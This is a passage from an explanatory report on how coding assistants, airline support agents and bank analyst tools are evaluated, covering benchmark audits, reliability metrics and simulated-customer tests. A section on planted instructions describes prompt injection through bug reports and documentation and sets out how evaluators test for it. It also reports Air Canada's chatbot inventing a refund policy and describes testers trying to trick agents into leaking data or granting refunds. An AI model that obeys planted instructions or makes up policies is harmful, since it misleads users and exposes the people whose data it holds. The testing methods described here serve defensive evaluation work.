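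Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and an employee who works with evaluators can still break a legitimate rule. But if the researchers did break one, OpenAI has not publicly told its remaining staff what they must avoid when answering evaluators' questions, and employees who are unsure what is allowed will probably say less.

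Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree in advance on how to handle information and on legal protections. Those terms should also cover the employees who answer the evaluators' questions. A written list of what staff may share, with a named person to approve anything else, would protect a company's secrets and give employees a document to cite in a dispute.

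## How are coding assistants evaluated, and by whom?

An outsider needs less help from the developer to test a coding assistant than to test a research agent used inside a laboratory. Anyone with a subscription can give the assistant a programming task and run the code it writes. Most published results therefore show how often an assistant finishes a task. A firm also needs to know whether the code is safe, whether its engineers can maintain it, and whether anyone will notice mistakes.

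### Three surfaces

Programmers use these assistants through three main surfaces, which differ in how much damage a mistake can do:

- In an editor, the assistant suggests the next few lines and the programmer accepts or ignores them. A bad suggestion does harm only if the programmer accepts it, so the main danger is a flaw that looks like ordinary code.
- In a repository (a software project's files and their history), an agent edits many files and runs commands. It can also delete work, install malicious software or send a password to a stranger. The programmer usually sees the finished change but may not watch each command.
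- In a build pipeline, the automated sequence that tests, packages and releases software, an agent may start work by itself whenever someone reports a bug. If it holds the credentials for publishing, a mistake can reach customers before any engineer sees it.

The software firm in the running example has the second kind, but it could drift towards the third without buying anything new. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where this began to happen. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it joins the main code. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and late in the study it started sending some of them through AI review and automatic approval. The engineers had the same assistant as before, but people no longer checked some of its work.

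The programmer's experience also matters. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, cited by He et al., found that the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. A novice who builds a shop's website with an agent can see that the page loads, but may not realise that strangers can download the customer list. An evaluator who recruits only professionals will probably underestimate how many errors survive when novices use the tool too.

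### How a repository benchmark works

Many public tests of coding agents follow the design of SWE-bench, which came out in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. Each problem is built from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

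The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which helps show that the agent has not broken something else. The agent resolves an issue only if every test passes, and its pass rate is the share of issues it resolves.

This design suits outsiders because they don't need access to the model's internals or a human grader. Its weakness is that the original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The programmer who fixed the issue created a function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests depend on that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can therefore solve the problem with a different function and still fail.

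OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The score on this set became the standard one for companies to report when they released a new model.

### Why the two leading benchmarks lost their standing

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 of those 500 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, as in the diagram example. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

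The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked in a way that made them more likely than most to be faulty. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests so weak that a wrong fix passes, because models seldom fail problems with such tests.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or answers during training. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, repeated parts of the description and the exact fix. A higher score might therefore mean a model had seen more of the answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

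OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model under the same setup. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, a problem that a uniform setup cannot fix, and retracted the company's recommendation.

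For this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The supervised agents identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). They disagreed most about tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

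A model can still pass a broken task. OpenAI says that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. It might have got past a weak test, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer. The flaws therefore push scores both up and down, so nobody can correct a published score by adding a fixed number of points.

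#### Can a developer audit its own exam?

OpenAI, which sells coding models, conducted both audits. It benefits if people blame the test for its models' failures, and it used its own models to decide which problems to examine. Still, it published examples that anyone can check, and it had to withdraw its own advice. Its findings about contamination and weak tests also cast doubt on its models' successes.

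The second audit has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviews the whole benchmark and judges 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tests that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. There is therefore little reason to think OpenAI invented the problem.

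### The replacements

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE. The company Datacurve built DeepSWE from 113 original tasks in five programming languages. According to a talk description from the AI Engineer conference, Datacurve commissioned new tasks instead of collecting old pull requests, so an agent has less chance of finding or remembering the answer.

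Commissioning tasks keeps the benchmark small, which makes its scores less precise. If an agent passes half of 113 tasks in a single run, the usual 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Comparing two agents task by task is more precise, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence that one is better.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, the current index gives equal weight to DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. Terminal-Bench tasks rely heavily on typed commands, while SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of questions about a repository. An agent can be good at one and mediocre at another, so the separate scores are more useful to a firm than the average.

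Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise it continuously. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that had public solutions and two that every model in the latest generation solved five times out of five. These revisions keep the test useful, but scores from last year's and this year's versions may not be comparable as a result.

Developers still have some influence over how outsiders use these tests. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because the software around a model can change its score. This request is reasonable if customers will use Codex, but the result is less useful to a firm whose engineers use a different coding tool.

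### What a pass rate leaves out

Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built a benchmark of 273 tasks from 26,314 real programming sessions, concentrating on cases where users had to repeat themselves or undo the agent's work. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 69.9% of the acceptance criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 26.4% of the tasks. On tasks that needed coordinated changes across a whole repository, it fully succeeded 17.9% of the time.

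These figures probably exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for requests that had caused trouble. Alibaba also develops some of the models tested, though its best one came third. The difference between 69.9% and 26.4% is still a reason to be cautious about scores that give credit for partial work.

Two agents with similar pass rates can also work quite differently. @IT's *ClaudeとGemini「AIコーディング解決率はほぼ同じ」 でも“解き方”に表れた正反対の「性格」* describes a test by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, of two models in its agent Junie on 523 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.6%. Opus did not run a check after its change in 123 cases, though it had solved the task in 68 of them. Gemini was more inclined to run checks, but it added unnecessary code in 15.3% of its runs, more than twice as often as Opus. An AI judge made some of these assessments.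 JetBrains warns that the findings apply to Junie and not to the models in general.

#### Maintainability

Unnecessary code makes a program harder to change later. Hidden tests do not measure this difficulty, since clumsy code can pass them as easily as clear code. To address this, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* combines tests of whether the program works with measures of whether the change follows the project's existing practices. This is closer to what a senior engineer looks for in a review, but somebody must decide which practices count.

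The research on longer-term effects is mixed, and a benchmark that takes an afternoon is unlikely to settle the question. He et al. cite studies in which AI tools made code more complex or added technical debt, the future work that a hasty solution creates. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al., who had different developers extend code written with AI help and found no penalty.

#### Insecure code

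A change can also pass every hidden test and still contain a security flaw. For example, an agent might write a login page that accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, but lets an attacker read the whole user database by typing a carefully chosen string into the form. The hidden tests would catch this only if the original programmers had thought to check for it.

An outside security evaluator therefore needs to check that the program works and then attack it, or have experts and scanning tools look for known types of flaw. The report should give the share of tasks where the code both works and withstands the attack. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs work and the evaluator breaks into 30 of those. The pass rate is 80%, but the firm could safely use the code from only 50% of the tasks.

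Testing whether a coding assistant writes secure code is different from the cyber evaluations that outsiders carry out on frontier models. Those evaluations measure whether a model can help someone attack other people's systems, which affects who should get access to it. A model that is very good at finding security flaws may still write flawed code when a user asks for a login page without mentioning security.

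A firm can use a second AI system to review code written by the first, but the second system also needs to be evaluated. GitHub, which sells an AI code reviewer as part of its assistant Copilot, has built a test for such reviewers. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), the test contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. It measures recall (the share of known problems that the reviewer finds) and precision (the share of its findings that match known problems), and users can view the results for security problems separately.

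GitHub compiled the list of known problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. A reviewer being tested can therefore have perfect recall and still miss a flaw that none of these sources caught. GitHub partly accounts for this by having an AI judge decide whether a reviewer's additional findings are valid. Outsiders can inspect the data and enter their own reviewers, but GitHub designed the test and uses it to improve its own product.

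#### Instructions planted in files

Coding agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, including bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's software. An attacker can hide an instruction in that text. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and may follow both. This is called prompt injection. Singapore AISI lists it among the risks evaluators should consider, along with unauthorised actions and agents that gain wider permissions than they should have.

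An evaluator can test for prompt injection by building an isolated copy of the firm's setup, with the same tools and permissions but fake passwords. The evaluator plants a harmless instruction where an outsider could put one, gives the agent an ordinary task, and checks whether it follows the planted instruction. The main result is the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which it does. The evaluator should also record how often the agent completes the ordinary task, because an agent could resist these attacks by refusing to read any files, which would make it useless to the firm.

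Even a low attack success rate may be too high if attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who files 100 bug reports has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Singapore AISI recommends identifying some failures as unacceptable regardless of the average score, and fixing and retesting the system when one occurs. It would be sensible to include giving an attacker the credentials for publishing software among these failures.

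Where the assistant runs matters more for planted instructions than for any of the tests above. If a planted instruction affects a suggestion in a code editor, a programmer still has to accept the bad code. If it affects an agent in the build pipeline, the attacker may be able to change the software the firm sends to its customers. The vendor can test its standard product against such attacks, but it does not know which credentials each firm has given the agent.

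### What happens in real firms

Benchmarks leave out the people who use the code, so some researchers study productivity at work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of the best-known trial, which METR published in 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and the tasks took 19% longer when they could.

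METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it did not go well. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

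Selection bias was a worse problem than the wide intervals. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them unaided. One said he avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep developers in the study. METR concluded that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date for current tools, and there is no equally good trial to replace it.

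METR's latest attempt gives every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of participants' reluctance to work without one. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This suggests the newer model helps more on that task, but it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

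#### More code, but who reads it?

He et al. studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. After comparing developers with their own earlier work and adjusting for changes that affected everyone, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase associated with AI.

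The company did not assign AI at random, so the size of that gain is uncertain, and some of He and colleagues' other statistical methods gave much smaller estimates. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues call their results an upper bound, not an industry average. In repositories from before 2022, the increase was about 12% and was not statistically significant.

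Reviewers bore much of the burden, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI systems reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Humans left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

He et al. found no sharp drop in code quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes soon after a merge were no more common than new features. But these measures miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to change in two years. He et al. say they can't rule out either problem.

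*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar accounts from developers elsewhere, based on a survey and interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code. Developers complained that pull requests were larger and more numerous, and that the people submitting them took too little care. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. So professionals may well be better than novices at catching errors, but only in code they have time to read.

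Extra code also does not always become extra software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. When developers used agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The increases were smaller for measures closer to what a customer would notice, which the researchers attribute to human bottlenecks in the later stages of development.

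The field studies also show how much evaluators depend on companies for this kind of evidence. He et al. had unusual independence, because the company supplied data but took no part in the analysis or writing, and none of its employees was an author. But the data are confidential, so nobody else can check the result. METR had less freedom in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

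### When should a firm hire its own evaluator?

Outsiders already test general programming ability fairly well, so a firm would gain little by paying for another leaderboard. A firm can often test for itself how well an assistant handles its own code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes how the data company built a benchmark from 65 of its own merged pull requests and the hidden tests that came with them. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes in Java alone but only 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++, a difference that a public benchmark of Python projects could not have shown.

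Snowflake builds one of the agents it compared, so its claim that this agent gave the best value is more suspect than its finding about Java and C++. A firm that only buys assistants doesn't have this conflict, but it still has a reason to favor a tool it has already paid for and told its engineers to use.

Vendors are in the best position to test how a change to their product affects users. GitHub, for instance, compared a new version of its reviewer with the old one in production and reported an 8% rise in the share of comments that led to code changes. An outsider can't run that experiment without GitHub's help. Because vendors also see attacks on many customers, they can notice a new kind of planted instruction before any single firm would. Customers can ask for such results but usually can't verify them.

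The best reason for a firm to hire an outsider is to test the security of its actual setup. The engineers who chose the agent's permissions probably thought those permissions were safe, so they are not the best people to look for what they missed. The case for outside testing is strongest when the agent can publish software or read customers' data without approval, when a fault could injure someone, or when the people using the agent cannot judge its code. A firm that makes insulin pumps should hire an outsider before an incident happens, while one that makes a restaurant-booking app can probably rely on its own reviewers, as long as they still read the changes.

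An outside security evaluator needs cooperation from the firm much more than from the assistant's developer. The evaluator should attack an isolated copy of the firm's setup and have its own engineers read a random sample of the AI-written changes the firm has already accepted, including those accepted without comment. If the engineers find serious flaws in that sample, the firm will know its review process is failing, however good the assistant's scores are. The firm should repeat the attacks when it gives the assistant new permissions or lets it merge code without a human reviewer.

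## How are customer-support agents evaluated, and by whom?

Passengers who use an airline's support chat did not choose the agent, and most cannot check its answers. An engineer can at least read the code a coding assistant writes, but a passenger usually asks about the refund policy because they don't know it. The agent also answers on the airline's behalf, so people may spend money based on what it says. It may have access to their travel and payment details and be able to issue refunds.

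The agent handles many conversations, mostly short, so rare errors add up. If it has 10,000 conversations a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it fails 100 passengers a day. An evaluator could easily miss a problem that rare, since even 300 test conversations have about a 5% chance of all going well at that failure rate. Evaluators therefore need either a lot of test conversations or a good idea of where to look for failures.

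### Who answers for an invented policy?

The best-known case about a support chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but could not get the refund.

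Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

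The decision has limited authority. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and it hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used AI at all, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, and an airline would find it hard to argue that using a more capable chatbot makes it less responsible.

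The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not say what testing would have been enough. A simple comparison of the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to would have caught the error. Lawsuits with such small awards are a weak incentive to pay for anything more thorough. An airline would have to lose hundreds of these cases before they cost as much as even the cheapest audit of a frontier developer, and few passengers will sue over a few hundred dollars.

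### How a simulated-customer test works

Companies cannot safely try out an unfinished agent on real passengers, so many evaluators use a second language model to play the customer. The standard design comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), which they developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-support agents. A test runs as follows:

1. The evaluator tells the simulated customer who they are and what they want. The agent cannot see these instructions.
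2. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for searching and changing a database of fictional customers and bookings.
3. The two talk until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required.

The original airline version has 50 tasks, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and suggest that the passenger cancel and rebook.

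Because the program mainly checks the database, the agent's wording can vary, and nobody has to read and grade each conversation. But the program can miss mistakes the agent makes along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent passes even if it breaks the policy by making the right change without first getting the customer's consent.

#### Reliability and pass^k

An agent may handle a request correctly on Monday and get the same request wrong on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If the evaluator runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

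pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or about 58%.

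In both examples, one conversation in ten goes wrong, so a pass^8 of 43% doesn't mean that 57% of passengers get bad service. The second agent's failures all fall on half of the tasks, so the airline could send those requests to staff until somebody fixes the problem. The first agent could fail on any task, so there is no obvious group of requests to send to staff.

Coding researchers often report a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense when a programmer can run several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. In airline customer support, neither the passenger nor the airline can try a refund several times and keep only the correct result.

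### What do agents score now?

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. Newer models scored much higher when Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, reran the English benchmark with a corrected scoring method. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.3% on the retail tasks and 87.3% on the airline tasks. On their Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5% on retail, 90.7% on airline, and 99.4% on a third set of tasks about mobile phone support.

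Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing the one in the answer key.

Yano and colleagues also found a scoring error that inflated the scores of weak models. The benchmark treated an empty reply as a technical fault, tried again up to three times, and left the conversation out of the average if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave empty replies in half of its airline conversations and still scored 93.3%. When they counted those conversations as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the best models, but the original scores could have misled a company looking for a cheap model.

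High scores on these tasks also don't show that an agent can work from a large company's internal documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking version in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules, and even the names of some of the tools it needs. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's recent transactions and the rules that apply to it mean the agent should cancel it instead. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Search was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was 39.7% even when the agent received the right documents at the start.

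Models have improved on this test too. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, and two other models were within a point of it. Sierra designed the tests, but Artificial Analysis ran them independently. Even the best model fails nearly half the tasks, so a company whose rules fill hundreds of documents should not rely on a model's results in the airline version.

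### What do simulated customers miss?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with 31 simulated customers. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulators were easier to deal with than people. They rarely got angry, and they tended to give all the details at once, whereas a real customer might just say they need help with a return and wait for the agent to ask which one. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, but this made it less realistic overall.

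People also judged the conversations differently from the program that checks the database. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Neither judgement is enough by itself, because a passenger may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, and the database won't show that a passenger had to explain the same problem four times.

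#### Which customers does the agent fail?

An average success rate can hide poor results for some groups of customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 18 retail tasks with participants from four countries. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was almost 19 percentage points among participants aged 55 and over, though only 22 of the Black participants were in that age range.

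The agent did slightly better with older speakers of Standard American English than with younger ones, so age alone did not explain the gap. An evaluator who compared only old and young customers, or only the two dialects, would have missed how badly the agent served one group. The agent used GPT-4o, so its success rates are out of date. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a company would have to test with its own customers to find out.

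The study provides less evidence about people who struggle with English. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria all described themselves as at least proficient, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Translating a test can introduce errors that cause an agent to fail. When Yano and colleagues used a mostly automatic method to put the retail tasks into Japanese, customers gave their names in Japanese script while the database held them in English, so the agent could not find their records. With one model, an AI judge attributed 54 failures in 342 conversations to the test, compared with four in the version that people had checked and adapted. A company using the automatic translation might have concluded that its agent was bad at Japanese.

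*CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a newer test that varies the simulated customer's behaviour and includes telecom and telehealth tasks. For phone lines, Sierra has also turned 278 of its text tasks into spoken conversations with the same scoring, so evaluators can compare an agent's performance in speech and in writing.

It is still difficult to test how agents respond to customers in distress. The participants in these studies were playing a part and could stop whenever they liked. None of them had to work out a fare rule on the day their grandmother died, as Moffatt did. Evaluators can't ethically put people in that position, but they can read real conversations in which passengers mentioned a death, an illness or a missed connection, and check what the agent told them.

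Zhou and colleagues still see a use for simulators, which are fast and repeatable. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the two methods rank the agents differently, the company should be wary of the simulated result.

### Leaks, manipulation and handover

A check of the final database can miss a serious privacy failure. An agent that reads a stranger's itinerary to a caller changes nothing in the database, so the conversation may pass. Singapore AISI notes that ordinary questions, as well as deliberate attacks, can trigger a leak. It advises evaluators to find out whether the leak occurs when the agent uses a tool or when it replies. An agent that fetches the wrong passenger's booking but doesn't mention it still has a fault, which evaluators would find only in the logs.

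For the airline, an evaluator could fill an isolated copy of the system with fictional bookings and then ask it for another passenger's booking. Some testers should try tricks, such as claiming to be the passenger's husband or a member of airline staff, while others should only mistype a booking number.

Testers should also try to talk the agent into refunds it ought to refuse. A database check would catch a wrongly issued refund, but only if the simulated customer pushes hard enough to get one, and most simulated customers give in too easily unless instructed otherwise. Shi and colleagues partly solve this by scripting the customer's behaviour at important moments, including requests that the agent should turn down. It makes sense to use human testers as well as scripts, because scripts make a test repeatable and humans can change tactics when the first one fails.

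The agent can also fail by passing too few conversations to staff, or too many. An agent that hands over every difficult case will make few mistakes but leave passengers waiting in a queue. The evaluator should therefore prepare cases that need a person and cases that don't, and count both kinds of error. Somebody should also check that the employee receives enough information to continue the conversation, because a handover fails if the passenger has to start again, even when the agent was right to make it.

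### Who does the testing?

The companies that sell support agents also strongly influence how others test them. Sierra says its experience building and deploying agents influenced the latest version of its benchmark. That experience helps Sierra choose realistic tasks, but relying on it also lets a seller decide what counts as good service. Sierra publishes the tasks, which allowed Yano and colleagues to find the faults in them, and it has included corrections from other users.

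Public tasks can also leak into the systems under test, as they did with coding benchmarks. Princeton University had to discard one harness from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the harness's examples included tasks from the test. The university has since stopped adding new models so that it can work on measuring reliability.

The airline can test its agent against its own records, but complaints are a poor guide to wrongly refused refunds, because passengers who believe what the agent tells them will not complain. Somebody has to check a random sample of refusals against the policy to find these cases.

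Deployers can also hire specialist testers. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 paired companies using generative AI with outside firms that tested their applications. Singapore AISI recommends the pilot as a guide for outside evaluators, especially those with few resources. The institute considers producing realistic test data one of the main difficulties in this work, and says testers should compare the data with real logs and show it to experts in the field. Automated grading is another difficulty, because an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same conversation and may share the biases of the agent it is judging. Human experts therefore still need to validate its results.

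Building a realistic test environment is also difficult. Singapore AISI cites its joint test of agents with South Korea's AI safety institute as work on this problem. The environment needs the same tools, filters and memory of past conversations as the live system, but must not be able to affect real customers. If testers leave out the memory, they will miss cases where the agent confuses today's trip with one the passenger cancelled last month.

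#### Certificates and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, with requirements in areas such as privacy, security and reliability. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that connects certification with insurance against agents' mistakes. Companies that want a certificate to show their customers and business partners pay for the assessment.

Insurance could make certification stricter, because the insurer loses money when a bad agent passes. That incentive is weaker if the organisation that sets the standard earns money from each new customer while a separate insurer bears the losses. Anyone relying on such a certificate should therefore ask who pays when the agent fails and who chose the assessor.

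Even an insurer that pays every claim has reason to care mainly about mistakes that lead to claims. A leak of 50,000 passengers' data could be very expensive for the insurer. If a thousand passengers each wrongly lost a $60 refund and never complained, the insurer would pay nothing, though the passengers would lose $60,000 in total. So the insurer has the least incentive to care about some of the errors that matter most to passengers.

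A certificate for a vendor's standard agent may be good evidence of how well the agent resists common attacks, but the evaluation doesn't cover the refund rules that each airline adds later.

### When is in-house testing enough?

Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing is sometimes enough. It is probably enough for many support agents. If a museum's chatbot only gives opening hours and directions, the museum's staff can write a few hundred questions, check the answers and correct the mistakes. They should rerun the questions whenever the model or the opening hours change.

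The standard for a more powerful agent is harder to set. Singapore AISI suggests comparing the agent with its previous version, with similar systems or with people who do the same job. The airline could give its agent and its staff the same sample of past requests. If staff refuse 3% of valid refunds and the agent refuses 2%, the agent may be an improvement, as long as passengers can still reach a person who will correct its errors.

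Kalkar and colleagues propose criteria that favour an outside evaluator when a support agent sees personal data, serves many people who are ill, distressed or not fluent in the language, or gives customers no easy way to reach a human. A hospital's booking agent may need an outside evaluator even if it never handles payments, because a patient who gives up on the chat may miss treatment.

The airline in the running example meets several of these conditions. It could keep most routine testing in-house and hire an outside evaluator for the parts where its interests or knowledge would distort the results. The evaluator should choose the sample of refused refunds, recruit the human testers and attack an isolated copy of the system. If the airline picks the conversations, the evaluator may never see those in which a passenger accepted a wrong answer and left.

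## How are analyst tools in regulated industries evaluated, and by whom?

Loan applicants depend on the bank's analysts to notice the credit tool's mistakes. The analysts are trained, and because they sign each decision, a careless analyst can face consequences.

Banks have more practice at checking models than airlines or most software firms because their supervisors have long expected it. This work is usually called model risk management. Much of it would suit language models, though American supervisors have chosen not to apply their guidance to them.

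### How a bank checks a model

For 15 years, the main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 and withdrew a 1997 guide for examiners on credit-scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, so many of their procedures probably still follow it.

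The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes much the same process. Take a scorecard, a statistical formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default:

- The bank enters the scorecard in an inventory of the models it is developing or using. It then judges how much the model matters, based on its purpose and on how much business depends on it. A scorecard behind $2 billion of loans deserves far more attention than a formula that predicts queues in a branch.
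- Validators examine whether the design makes sense and compare its predictions with what happened. If the scorecard predicted that 4% of a group would default and 9% did, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild it. Validation normally comes before first use, but in an emergency the bank can start early with tighter limits.
- Throughout the model's life, objective experts criticise it and get the bank to change it where necessary. The agencies call this "effective challenge". It takes expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. A junior validator who finds a serious flaw but cannot get anyone to fix it does not meet the last condition.
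- Staff keep monitoring the scorecard as customers, products and markets change. A formula built when interest rates were low may fail when they rise.

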